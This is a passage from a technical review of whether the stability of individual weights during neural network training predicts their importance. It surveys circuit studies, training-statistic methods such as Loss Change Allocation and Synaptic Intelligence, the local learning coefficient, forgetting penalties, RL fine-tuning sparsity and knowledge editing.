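Gao and colleagues have evidence that the circuits reflect something in the full model. Deleting only the parts in the circuits severely harmed performance, so the model was using them. They also used one circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close one list or two. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake on long lists, which would be hard to explain if the circuit were only a product of the search. But Gao and colleagues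 examined just three circuits closely, and chose them because they looked simple.

An unfaithful circuit can include weights that the full model doesn't rely on, or leave out weights that it does. If stability is compared with membership in such a circuit, some of the labels are wrong, and even a perfect measure of importance would appear to do badly.

### What a single weight does

The July 2026 study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights and does not start from a task. The experimenters use the deletion test from the fourth section to find where in a text a weight matters most, then ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

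To test a rule, the experimenters keep the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't, and compare each result with deleting the weight everywhere. Suppose deleting it everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, but keeping it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.00002. The rule has then recovered 95% of the effect. A rule passes if keeping the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, keeping it only elsewhere recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

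The strictest version of the test repeats this on ten new samples of text. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Nine weights lead into one neuron that responds to numbers. Some of these weights respond to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit numbers. Describing the whole neuron as a number detector would have missed this difference.

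Single weights can therefore be a sensible unit of analysis in a model trained to make them so. In the dense models, almost no weights had a rule that held up on new text. The true shares of weights with a clear role may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning, and so could miss some roles. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

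Ordinary models also make it hard to measure whether stable weights are important, because the effects of deleting weights are often close to the limit of what the test can detect. Deleting a weight changed the loss by anything from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, and no weight sampled from Pythia-70M had an effect of 0.0001 or more.

### When training fixes a direction but not the weights

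In a dense model, training may keep a combination of weights constant while each weight moves. Suppose two weights, a and b, receive the same input and feed the same unit, so that only their sum affects the output. If the best sum is 1, the loss is 4(a + b − 1)². Here are four checkpoints from an invented run:

| Checkpoint | a | b | a + b | Rise in loss from deleting a | Rise in loss from deleting b |
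| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 6.76 |

The weights a and b both look unstable, although the network computes exactly the same function at every checkpoint. Deletion tests would also give different results each time, with a mattering far more at the second checkpoint and b at the third. The sum of the two weights, which corresponds to a direction in weight space, stays constant during training.

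In a real network, other inputs or units usually distinguish these two weights slightly, so the direction is only nearly flat and batch noise can cause the drift by moving the weights along it. If the direction were perfectly flat, batch noise wouldn't move the weights along it, and weight decay would only pull them towards the same value.

The weights in an attention head can change without changing its output at all. A head multiplies its input by one matrix to extract information and by another to write it to the residual stream, and only the product of the two matrices affects the model. Doubling every entry in the first and halving every entry in the second therefore leaves the output the same, as do some more complicated changes that mix the entries. The name mover score and the virtual weights from the fourth section both depend on the product, so we can't use either to determine whether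 the individual entries stayed the same.

Parameter decomposition tries to find the directions that matter by writing a network's weights as a sum of simple components, each of which can involve many weights. Braun and colleagues introduced one version in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed another the same year. Both look for components such that only a few are needed for any one input. The score then applies to a learned component instead of a single matrix entry. In the example above, a good decomposition would contain the sum of a and b, and tracking that component would show that it was stable.

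*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* points out that a learned decomposition might reflect the objective used to find it as well as the network's computation. Tracking components through training would also be difficult, because a decomposition of the final model may not suit earlier checkpoints, and decomposing each checkpoint separately would produce different sets of components that researchers would have to match.

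### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies has correlated the stability of individual weights with membership in a circuit. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training without measuring how far the weights moved. Bali and colleagues compared finished models. The two studies of sparse models identify important weights but don't follow them during training.

A researcher could use the Pythia checkpoints for a first version of the comparison. They would identify the circuits at the end of training, then test whether weights in those circuits' heads had changed less than weights of similar magnitude in other heads of the same layers. The comparison would need several tasks, because a head outside the names circuit may be essential for another task. It would also need a separate analysis of heads that changed roles, such as head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, which was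 in the names circuit at the end of training but had a different role earlier.

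## Can statistics recorded during training tell interpretability researchers where to look?

Ablating each weight in a 7-billion-weight model separately, at one second each, would take one machine about 220 years. Interpretability researchers therefore need a shortlist, and even a statistic that only weakly predicts importance could shorten the search. In the first section's example, where one weight in 10,000 is important and stable weights are five times as likely to be, searching only stable weights would cut the average number of ablations needed to find an important one from about 10,000 to about 2,000.

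Researchers also have to weigh training statistics against scores from the finished model, which take little compute. One backward pass over a batch of text gives the gradient for every weight, and a few hundred passes can produce a saliency or Fisher score for each.

### The cost of recording movement

To measure late variance, a training program needs a running mean and a running variance for each weight. It can update both at every step without storing the weight's history. At 32-bit precision, they take 8 bytes per weight, or 56 GB for 7 billion weights. AdamW already keeps two running averages of the same size, so the record would double the optimizer's memory. Updating the record only every hundredth step would reduce the computation, and keeping it in ordinary memory would avoid using the graphics processor's memory.

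The simplest formula for variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average, can fail at this precision. If a weight stays near 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, its variance is 0.00000001. But its square is about 0.25, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000003 apart, so the rounding error can be larger than the variance. Subtracting the weight's value in a saved checkpoint before squaring avoids this, because the program then works with small differences.

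These are the approximate costs for 7 billion weights and a run of 143,000 steps:

| Record | Storage | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running mean and variance | 56 GB | A few operations per weight per step |
| Path length | 28 GB | A few operations per weight per step |
| AdamW's average squared gradients | 28 GB | None |
| 154 checkpoints at 16-bit precision | 2.2 TB | None |
| All the weights at every step | 4,000 TB | None |
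| Effect of deleting each weight | 28 GB | 7 billion evaluations |

### What saved checkpoints can recover

Most researchers can't record statistics during someone else's training run, so they depend on published checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154, saved at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of about 7,000 new checkpoints.

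These checkpoint files give each weight's net displacement between any two saved steps, apart from rounding error. They also show whether a weight keeps its sign and rank from one checkpoint to the next, but not any change that reverses in between.

Late variance is harder to recover. With 20 independent checkpoints, the estimate for a weight whose fluctuations are normally distributed has a standard error of about 32%. Weights in flat directions change so slowly that their checkpoints aren't independent, which makes the error larger. Pythia's learning rate also fell during most of training, so a weight's fluctuations were smaller in later checkpoints.

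A weight's path length can't be recovered from saved checkpoints. Lan, Liu and colleagues found in *LCA* (2019) that weights in one image classifier reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. At that rate, a weight would reverse about 150 times between two Pythia checkpoints. Checkpoints also don't include the gradients at each step, so they can show that a weight moved but not whether the move helped.

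### Crediting a weight for what its movement achieved

Loss Change Allocation, the method that Lan and colleagues introduced, divides each change in the loss among the weights that moved:

allocation = gradient × (new weight − old weight)

The gradient here is for the loss on the whole training set, not only the current batch. For small steps, the allocations of all the weights add up to the change in the loss. A weight's allocation is negative if its move lowered the loss and positive if its move raised it.

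The formula is less accurate for larger steps. Suppose a weight with curvature 10 moves from 0.1 above its best value to 0.05 below it. The gradient at the start is 1, so the allocation is 1 × (−0.15), or −0.15. The loss actually changes by only −0.0375, because the slope flattens and then reverses. Lan and colleagues therefore average the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times. Here the gradients are 1, 0.25 and −0.5, so the average is 0.25 and the allocation is 0.25 × (−0.15), or exactly −0.0375.

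Barely more than half of the weights helped at a typical step. These are the averages over training, leaving out weights with an allocation of zero:

| Network and data | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| AllCNN, small photos | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-20, small photos | 50.7% | 50.3% |

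Most weights alternated between helping and hurting, with each helping at about half of the steps, and no fixed group of weights produced the learning. Distinguishing a weight that helps at 50.7% of steps from one that helps at exactly half would take about 20,000 independent steps. The sizes of the contributions are more informative than how often a weight helps, because a small share of very large contributions accounts for much of the learning.

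In ten runs of ResNet-20 with momentum, changes to the first and last layers raised the loss overall, while changes to every other layer lowered it. Under Adam, changes to the first layer of ResNet-20 still raised the loss consistently, but changes to the last two did so only in some runs, and no layer of AllCNN had this effect.

Lan and colleagues tested these leads by changing the training. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values did not improve the result, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. Freezing the last layer lowered the final loss on both training and test images. The researchers suspected that the last layer responded too late to changes in the others. Momentum of 0.9 makes each update rely on gradients that are nine steps old on average, so they reduced the last layer's momentum to shorten this delay. The layer's contribution improved almost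 in proportion, and it eventually reduced the loss so much that neighbouring layers began to increase it.

The interventions confirmed that training these layers was unproductive, but the network may still need them. The classifier can't produce answers without its last layer. In the tests described in the third section, Gavrikov and colleagues found the first and last layers critical in every version of a larger ResNet. A researcher who used Loss Change Allocation to choose which layers to study would have ranked two of the most important ones at the bottom.

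The method has the same limitation for single weights, because a weight that never moves gets an allocation of zero even if the network depends on its starting value. About 20% of the weights in the fully connected network had no effect at a typical step, mostly because they connect to pixels that are blank in every image. Allocation alone can't distinguish these useless weights from useful ones that training left unchanged. Lan and colleagues suggest pruning by total allocation as a next step but did not try it.

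The correction also requires a lot of computation. Each step needs at least two gradients computed on 50,000 training images, and each of those gradients takes about as much computation as 390 ordinary steps with batches of 128. For a language model, researchers would have to replace the training set with a small fixed sample of text.

### Synaptic Intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli avoided this cost in a 2017 method called Synaptic Intelligence. They used the batch gradient, which training computes anyway, and divided each weight's total contribution by its squared net displacement:

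importance = Σ(−batch gradient × step) / (net displacement² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the squared distance makes the score an estimate of curvature. If the loss is a parabola with curvature h, moving a weight a distance d to its best value lowers the loss by ½hd², and dividing by d² leaves ½h.

This formula gives stability a sensible role because, in principle, staying near its starting value raises a weight's score only if training was acting on that weight. If two weights lowered the loss equally, the one with the smaller net displacement scores higher. A weight attached to a dead unit scores zero, since its gradient is zero.

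Lan and colleagues point out that computing this sum with the batch gradient overestimates how much a weight contributed. Under plain gradient descent, each step is the batch gradient times minus the learning rate, so each term in the sum is the squared batch gradient times the learning rate and can't be negative. Even a weight that only jitters around its best value is credited with a contribution at every step. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the batch noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average squared batch gradient is 0.01 + 1, or 1.01, which is 101 times the value without noise.

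Benzing later argued that the method works because of this error. Each Adam step includes a share of the current batch gradient, divided by the square root of the mean squared gradient. Multiplying that step by the same batch gradient gives a term that averages roughly the square root of the mean squared gradient. The sum is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. If ξ is also large compared with most squared displacements, the denominator varies little between weights, and the final ranking is close to a ranking by Fisher information.

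If Benzing is right, Synaptic Intelligence provides evidence for the value of squared gradients but little evidence about weight movement. Researchers have mostly tested the method by whether it protects old skills during later training (see the next section), rather than by deleting the weights it ranks highest.

### AdamW's squared gradients

A researcher who wants squared gradients can simply read them from the optimizer. For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average v, which it updates at each step:

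new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × batch gradient²

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, asked whether AdamW's v can replace the Fisher information. One difference is that the Fisher estimate squares each example's gradient and then averages, whereas AdamW averages over the batch and then squares. Two examples with gradients of 3 and −3 give a Fisher value of 9, but if they form one batch, its gradient is zero. Over many random batches near a minimum, the average squared batch gradient is about the Fisher value divided by the batch size. Dividing by the batch size rescales the values for all weights equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

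As explained earlier, squared gradients match curvature only if the model's probabilities match the data. The derivation in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) also requires the model to be at its optimum and the curvature of the network's own function to be negligible. Away from the optimum, squared gradients computed with the real next tokens give a biased estimate of curvature. *Less is MoE* (2026) warns that this bias can be considerable in a pretrained model.

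Li and colleagues found that v worked about as well as the Fisher estimate in practice. These are results from four of their six tests (higher is better):

| Test | Fisher | AdamW's or Adam's v | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier after pruning 75% of its weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| BERT with only selected weights kept at their fine-tuned values | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Eight fine-tuned language models merged into one | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
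| Ten image tasks learned in turn | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

The small differences between the first two columns mean little. When Li and colleagues trained the image classifier for 10 epochs instead of 15, v did slightly better in the pruning test. When they merged each model's best checkpoint instead of its last, the Fisher estimate did better, 59.0 to 55.1.

The first two tests intervene by removing or resetting weights according to the score, and they show that v ranks weights far better than chance. But the "neither" baseline in both tests was a random choice, so they don't show that v beats magnitude. They also changed a large share of the weights at once, so they don't show whether the top-ranked weight is worth a researcher's attention.

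*Hidden in Plain Sight* applies the idea to large language models, scoring each weight by ½vw² and gradually deleting the lowest-scoring weights as training continues. With 90% of its weights removed, the smaller Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 11.60, compared with 13.18 when the same share was deleted by magnitude all at once and the model was then retrained. The score may not explain the difference, because the two methods also differ in when they prune and how they divide the deletions among layers. On a much smaller model, computing the Fisher information afresh brought no consistent gain over v, which supports using v as a shortcut. But the squared gradients in v came from the retraining, so the experiment doesn't test whether those left over from pretraining would work.

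### What the running average forgets

The average v covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 1,000 steps for Adam's default β₂ of 0.999 but only 20 for 0.95, a common choice for language models. If a weight receives a gradient once every 200 steps, a β₂ of 0.999 leaves 82% of that gradient's contribution to v just before the next one arrives, while 0.95 leaves only 0.004%. A weight that matters for a rare word or fact could therefore have a very low score if the score comes from a v saved at the end of training.

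A short memory also makes v noisier. For normally distributed gradients, its typical error is about 3% at 0.999 and 23% at 0.95. In Li and colleagues' ten-task experiment, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.8% when they trained with 0.95. Saving v at several checkpoints and averaging the copies would recover some of the missing history.

Using v instead of computing the Fisher information can save anywhere from seconds to hours. Computing the Fisher information took Li and colleagues between 2.5 seconds for the image classifier and about 14 hours for a set of 22 language tasks, while loading v usually took less than a tenth of a second. But developers rarely publish the optimizer's state, which includes v, so researchers outside the company that trained a model usually have to compute the Fisher information themselves.

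For judging stability, v is most useful as a check on weights that appear still. If a weight hasn't moved and its v is zero, it received no gradient from recent batches, as happens when it is attached to a dead unit. If its v is well above zero, it did receive gradients, but either they cancelled out or rounding erased the updates. A v well above zero therefore rules out a lack of gradient, but not the other misleading causes of stillness from the second section.

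### From large updates to a neuron's function

Another approach is to find weights that moved a lot and identify the text that moved them. In an experiment described in a forum post, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia articles and recorded how much each training example changed each weight. At every step they kept the 1,000 largest changes, which involved about 0.13% of the weights. For each weight on these lists, they looked for words unusually common in the examples that caused its large changes. One weight's examples contained "Federer" six times as often as the training text as a whole, along with other sporting words.

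Many of the listed weights belonged to the same neurons, so the researchers tested whole neurons by setting them to zero. The changes had linked a neuron in the last layer to the word "war". The model predicted "war" in 232 places, whether with the neuron, without it, or both, and removing the neuron changed the prediction in 56% of them. In the post's examples, the model predicted "war" only after the neuron was removed, so the neuron had been suppressing that prediction. Its activations on "war" were unremarkable, so a search of activations alone would have missed it.

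This is the most direct case in which an ablation confirmed a lead from training updates, but the success is modest. Removing the neuron changed predictions of "film" and "song" about as often as predictions of "war", and the post doesn't report how often removing a random neuron would affect "war". Removing a neuron that the method linked to sport changed only 14% of the predictions involving "season". The method produced leads for 46 neurons, and ablation at least partly supported 23 of them. The clear cases were all in the last layer. Removing one neuron in the first layer affected predictions of 330 tokens, of which the method had identified only 8.

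The method also starts from the weights with the biggest jumps, not the most stable ones. The models were trained with plain gradient descent, in which an unusual example can cause an unusually large step. AdamW rescales its steps, so the same search might need to use raw gradients instead of weight changes. Storage is another obstacle. Recording these small networks during training took 882 GB, though they had only roughly 770,000 weights outside the embeddings. The researchers estimate that a model the size of GPT-3 would need 490 exabytes, or about 350 million times the storage for a running mean and variance of each weight.

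### Sudden learning and the size of updates

A second forum post tested an idea closer to the stability hypothesis. Its author expected part of a network to stop changing once it has learned a concept, while other parts adapt to it. If so, the size of the updates should reveal grokking, a sudden improvement after a long period with little progress.

The author measured how much attention heads changed between checkpoints of one-, two- and three-layer models, around the time that induction heads form. Induction heads need at least two layers, so the one-layer model served as a control. In the larger models, the future induction heads were among those that changed most, and their changes rose and then fell. But the updates in the one-layer model rose and fell at about the same time, and one of its heads stood out even more than the future induction heads did. Something other than the formation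 of induction heads, perhaps the learning-rate schedule, must explain at least part of the pattern. The author found no simple link between update size and sudden learning, and did not ablate anything.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for phases in statistics of the whole model, such as the overall size of the weights and how much they vary. They fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, producing a "training map" of the run. Most runs passed through the states in order and at similar times. Two of the ten runs of the model with 410 million weights took a different route, and their maps diverged before their accuracy dropped.

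For the 410-million-weight models, a regression of final accuracy on these maps gave an R² of 0.99, which overstates how well the maps predict accuracy. The regression used five counts, four of which could vary independently, to explain ten runs, so even random data would give an average R² of 0.44. Much of the variation in accuracy also came from the two failed runs. For the 160-million-weight models, where no run failed, R² was 0.03. Predictions became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computing time by stopping a bad run.

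Researchers might still use a map to choose which part of training to examine. In the 160-million-weight models, the first change of state came at about step 2,000, or 4 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues saw a head in Pythia-160M begin to act as a name mover at that point. But the learning rate also finished its initial rise around then, which alone could have changed the weight statistics. Van der Wal and colleagues did not intervene on the models and say that such experiments may be necessary to connect the states to circuits. The maps also can't be used to identify a particular weight, because they summarize all the weights together.

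### The local learning coefficient

Late variance is hard to interpret because training supplies the noise, and the noise is stronger for some weights than for others. The local learning coefficient comes from a similar measurement with noise that the researcher controls. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied it to one attention head at a time. They held the rest of the model fixed and let the head's weights wander. At each step, the gradient pushed the weights towards lower loss, a second force pulled them back towards their original values, and the program added random noise of equal strength to every weight. The coefficient is

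λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − original loss)

where nβ sets how strongly the loss constrains the walk.

If the loss is a parabola with curvature h in a single weight, and there is no second force, the walk has a variance of 1/(nβh). The loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, so λ is ½ whatever the curvature. A flat direction adds nothing. In this simple case, λ is half the number of directions that the loss constrains, regardless of how steep they are.

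The second force makes the estimate depend on curvature after all. For one weight with curvature h, the estimate becomes ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ), where γ is the strength of the force. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, which gives 0.07 for a curvature of 1 and 0.47 for a curvature of 100. The absolute values therefore depend on the settings, and Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads more.

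"Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient" tracked this coefficient for 16 heads during the training of a two-layer model with about 3 million weights. The coefficient rose and fell similarly in heads with the same function, so a clustering program could sort most heads into types from these curves alone. Induction heads ended with lower values than heads that had memorized many common phrases. The coefficient seems to measure how much information a head holds, but a simple head can be as important as a complicated one.

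### Leads that ablation confirmed

The most useful leads came from repeating the measurement on particular kinds of text. Two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. As they expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient.

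Another lead was a head in the first layer whose coefficient on simple phrases fell during training. Wang and colleagues suspected that it had begun to support a bracket-matching head in the second layer. Ablating the first-layer head early in training harmed predictions of word fragments such as the end of "transactions", but ablating it at the end of training harmed predictions of closing brackets. They also removed the contribution of the first layer's phrase-memorizing heads from only the bracket-matching head's input. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets, which supports the idea that the two layers had started to work together.

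The first-layer head stood out because its role had shifted, like the roles of several Pythia heads in the previous section.

The coefficient takes much more computation than the other statistics. Each estimate took four walks of 200 steps, so measuring all 16 heads at one checkpoint took 12,800 steps. Doing this at 50 checkpoints would take 640,000 steps, about 13 times as many as the training run. Estimating it for a single weight would take 800 steps, which is more work than ablating the weight.

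Even for heads, ablation is a strong alternative to the learning coefficient. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different input and measured the rise in loss throughout training. By the end of training, ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the learning coefficient did, and it generally took less compute. Ablation more clearly singled out a first-layer head that attended mostly to spaces early in training, while the coefficient more clearly showed that this head later became an ordinary phrase-memorizing one.

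## Can these statistics choose which weights to edit or protect?

Developers also pick out weights to change a model. They may want to teach it a new task without losing old abilities, correct a single fact, or remove something it shouldn't know, such as a person's phone number. Each job depends on a different property of a weight. To protect an old ability, developers need to find the weights that would disturb it if they changed. To correct a fact, they need weights that can change one output without affecting others, even if the model didn't previously use those weights for that output. To remove knowledge, they need to find everywhere the model stores it, or someone may be able to recover it.

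### Penalties that hold important weights still

Training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

penalty = λ × sum over weights of F × (new value − old value)²

F is the weight's Fisher information on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose two weights start at 0, and the new task's loss for each is ½(w − 1)², which alone would move them to 1. With λ = ½, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F). A weight with F = 0.1 moves to 0.91, and one with F = 10 moves to 0.09.

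Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, use the same kind of penalty with a different score. They replace F with the average size of this gradient over a set of inputs:

importance = average of |gradient of (length of the output)²|

The gradient of the loss is close to zero once a network has learned a task, but the gradient of the output usually isn't. Computing the score also doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can use whatever inputs the network receives in deployment.

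A network with one weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 has an output of 1 and a score of 4. If the weight were 0, the score would be 0, even though a small change to the weight would change the output just as much. Computing the score from the output itself instead of its squared length avoids this problem but takes a separate backward pass for each output. In Aljundi and colleagues' tests, networks forgot almost equally little with either version.

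Those tests trained an image classifier on one task and then another, using pictures of birds, flowers and indoor scenes. These are averages over four pairs of tasks, in percentage points for the loss and percent for the accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy lost on first task | Accuracy on second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 9.6 | 55.4 |
| Equal penalty on every weight | 2.6 | 52.2 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 1.7 | 53.6 |
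| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 1.2 | 53.4 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.8 | 53.1 |

The method that applied an equal penalty to all weights and then averaged the models prevented almost three quarters of the forgetting. The importance scores prevented more and left the network freer to learn the second task, so they carry useful information about which weights to protect.

The scores protect different weights depending on the inputs used to compute them. In a sequence of eight tasks, Aljundi and colleagues computed the scores on just one kind of flower. Forgetting was 2% for that flower but 8% for the whole flower dataset. The network had more freedom to learn the other tasks, and its accuracy on the last one was 84% instead of 69%.

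These methods make important weights stable, but that doesn't show that stable weights are important. In a network trained with such a penalty, the penalty itself would create a correlation between stability and importance. Ordinary training doesn't hold a weight still just because an older task depends on it.

Aljundi and colleagues also point out that a pretrained network may use some weights for a new task without changing them much. Synaptic Intelligence builds its score from movement during training, so it underestimates the importance of these weights.

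### Does movement of important weights predict forgetting?

In language models, reinforcement learning tends to damage old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use. To see what predicts forgetting, they used a small network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone, with many different settings, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

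They then fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of change. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| What changed | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Output probabilities on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weights, distance weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

The change in output probabilities here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It predicted forgetting less well in the language models, but the R² was still 0.71.

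Weighting by Fisher information did no better than the spectral norm, which measures the largest effect a matrix of changes can have on any input, without accounting for each weight's importance. This is a little surprising, because for small changes ½ × F × (change)², where F is the Fisher information, approximates the KL divergence on the old task. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for that approximation to hold. However, the experiment compared whole training runs, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from protecting the weights with the highest Fisher scores.

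A score can also become outdated during fine-tuning. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature for a is then b². If b falls from 2 to 1, the curvature for a falls from 4 to 1, even if a doesn't change. In the pruning tests in the fourth section, scores computed once did much worse than scores recomputed after every round. Shenfeld and colleagues don't report whether recomputing the Fisher information during fine-tuning would have improved its predictions.

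### Which weights stay still during fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged even without a penalty for changing them. The figures from Mukherjee and colleagues in the first section relied on a fixed tolerance, which can count too many or too few weights as unchanged, depending on each weight's magnitude. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bfloat16 value was identical before and after training. By this stricter test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%.

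The share of weights that stay unchanged seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training, which they count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the data were unfamiliar to the model. Some of these figures come from public checkpoints, so differences in learning rate may also have contributed.

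The same weights tend to change in different runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, 60.5% of the weights updated in one run were also updated in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They also repeated the training after freezing the weights that had not changed in the original run. The resulting models did as well as or better than the originals. In one case, the average score on a mathematics test was 72.2% instead of 69.8%.

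In that case, 90.5% of the weights ended at the same value in both models. But the frozen weights matched automatically, because they hadn't changed in the original run either. If they made up about 80% of the model, only about half of the trained weights matched.

### How much of the stillness is rounding?

Almost all the weights that stay unchanged still receive gradients. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. At the learning rate used, 0.000003, one typical step can't change the stored value of a weight much larger than 0.0008. The paper predicted from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of the updates in a single step.

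Even with a float32 master copy, a weight of 0.5 that was pushed the same way at every step would still look unchanged after 400 steps at this learning rate. This may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no changes in normalization weights, which are often close to 1.

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in float32, the model performed equally well but no longer had unchanged weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes float32 updates as nearly dense, while about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate changed most of the apparently fixed weights, which is hard to explain if those weights had no gradient.

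Rounding may also explain part of the agreement between runs. Every run starts from the same pretrained model, so the same large weights need the largest updates to change.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding only exaggerates a real pattern. They studied "principal" weights, the largest entries in an approximation of a weight matrix built from its few strongest components. Earlier experiments showed that disturbing these weights sharply harms a model's reasoning, so they use them as a stand-in for high curvature. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

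This is some of the best evidence for the stability hypothesis in large language models, because weights that are sensitive to small changes also seem to move little during training. The finding also fits the theory. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so each step should change the model's behaviour only slightly. If a step can change the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, a weight with Fisher information F can move by at most about √(2K/F) when no other weight moves. With K = 0.00005, that limit is 0.01 for F = 1 and 0.001 for F = 100.

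But the limit doesn't predict how far weights will move. AdamW gives weights steps of similar size regardless of their Fisher information, and it could stay within the limit by moving all of them a little. Principal weights also tend to be large, so rounding would hide more of their updates even if training updated all weights equally.

To test their explanation, Zhu and colleagues rotated the matrices in some layers without changing what the model computed. After training, the updated positions in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. But rotation also changes the size of individual weights, which affects which updates rounding hides, so rounding alone could produce the same result. A better test would compare how far principal weights and other weights of the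 same magnitude move in float32.

The pattern also depends on the kind of training. Zhu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning concentrates its changes in the principal weights, which change little under reinforcement learning. If so, the same weights can be among the most stable in one stage and the least stable in another, even though the model depends on them in both.

When they froze the large principal weights and trained the other 70% or so of the model, its behaviour changed at nearly the same pace as in full training, and it reached comparable accuracy. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst. A version of LoRA that targets the strongest components brought no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. A developer can find the principal weights in the pretrained model before fine-tuning starts, so choosing what to freeze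 doesn't require a record of how the weights moved.

### Finding a fact and changing it

A researcher who wants to edit a fact may first look for where the model stores it. Causal tracing does this by corrupting the input and then restoring some of the model's original internal outputs. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks. If the probability rises to 0.462, the tracing effect is (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

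In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this effect predicts where an edit will succeed. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and replaced each with a false one. Their main method, ROME, makes one coordinated change across a down_proj matrix. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved, so an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

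In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's scores were so high that they left little variation for tracing to explain, averaging 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

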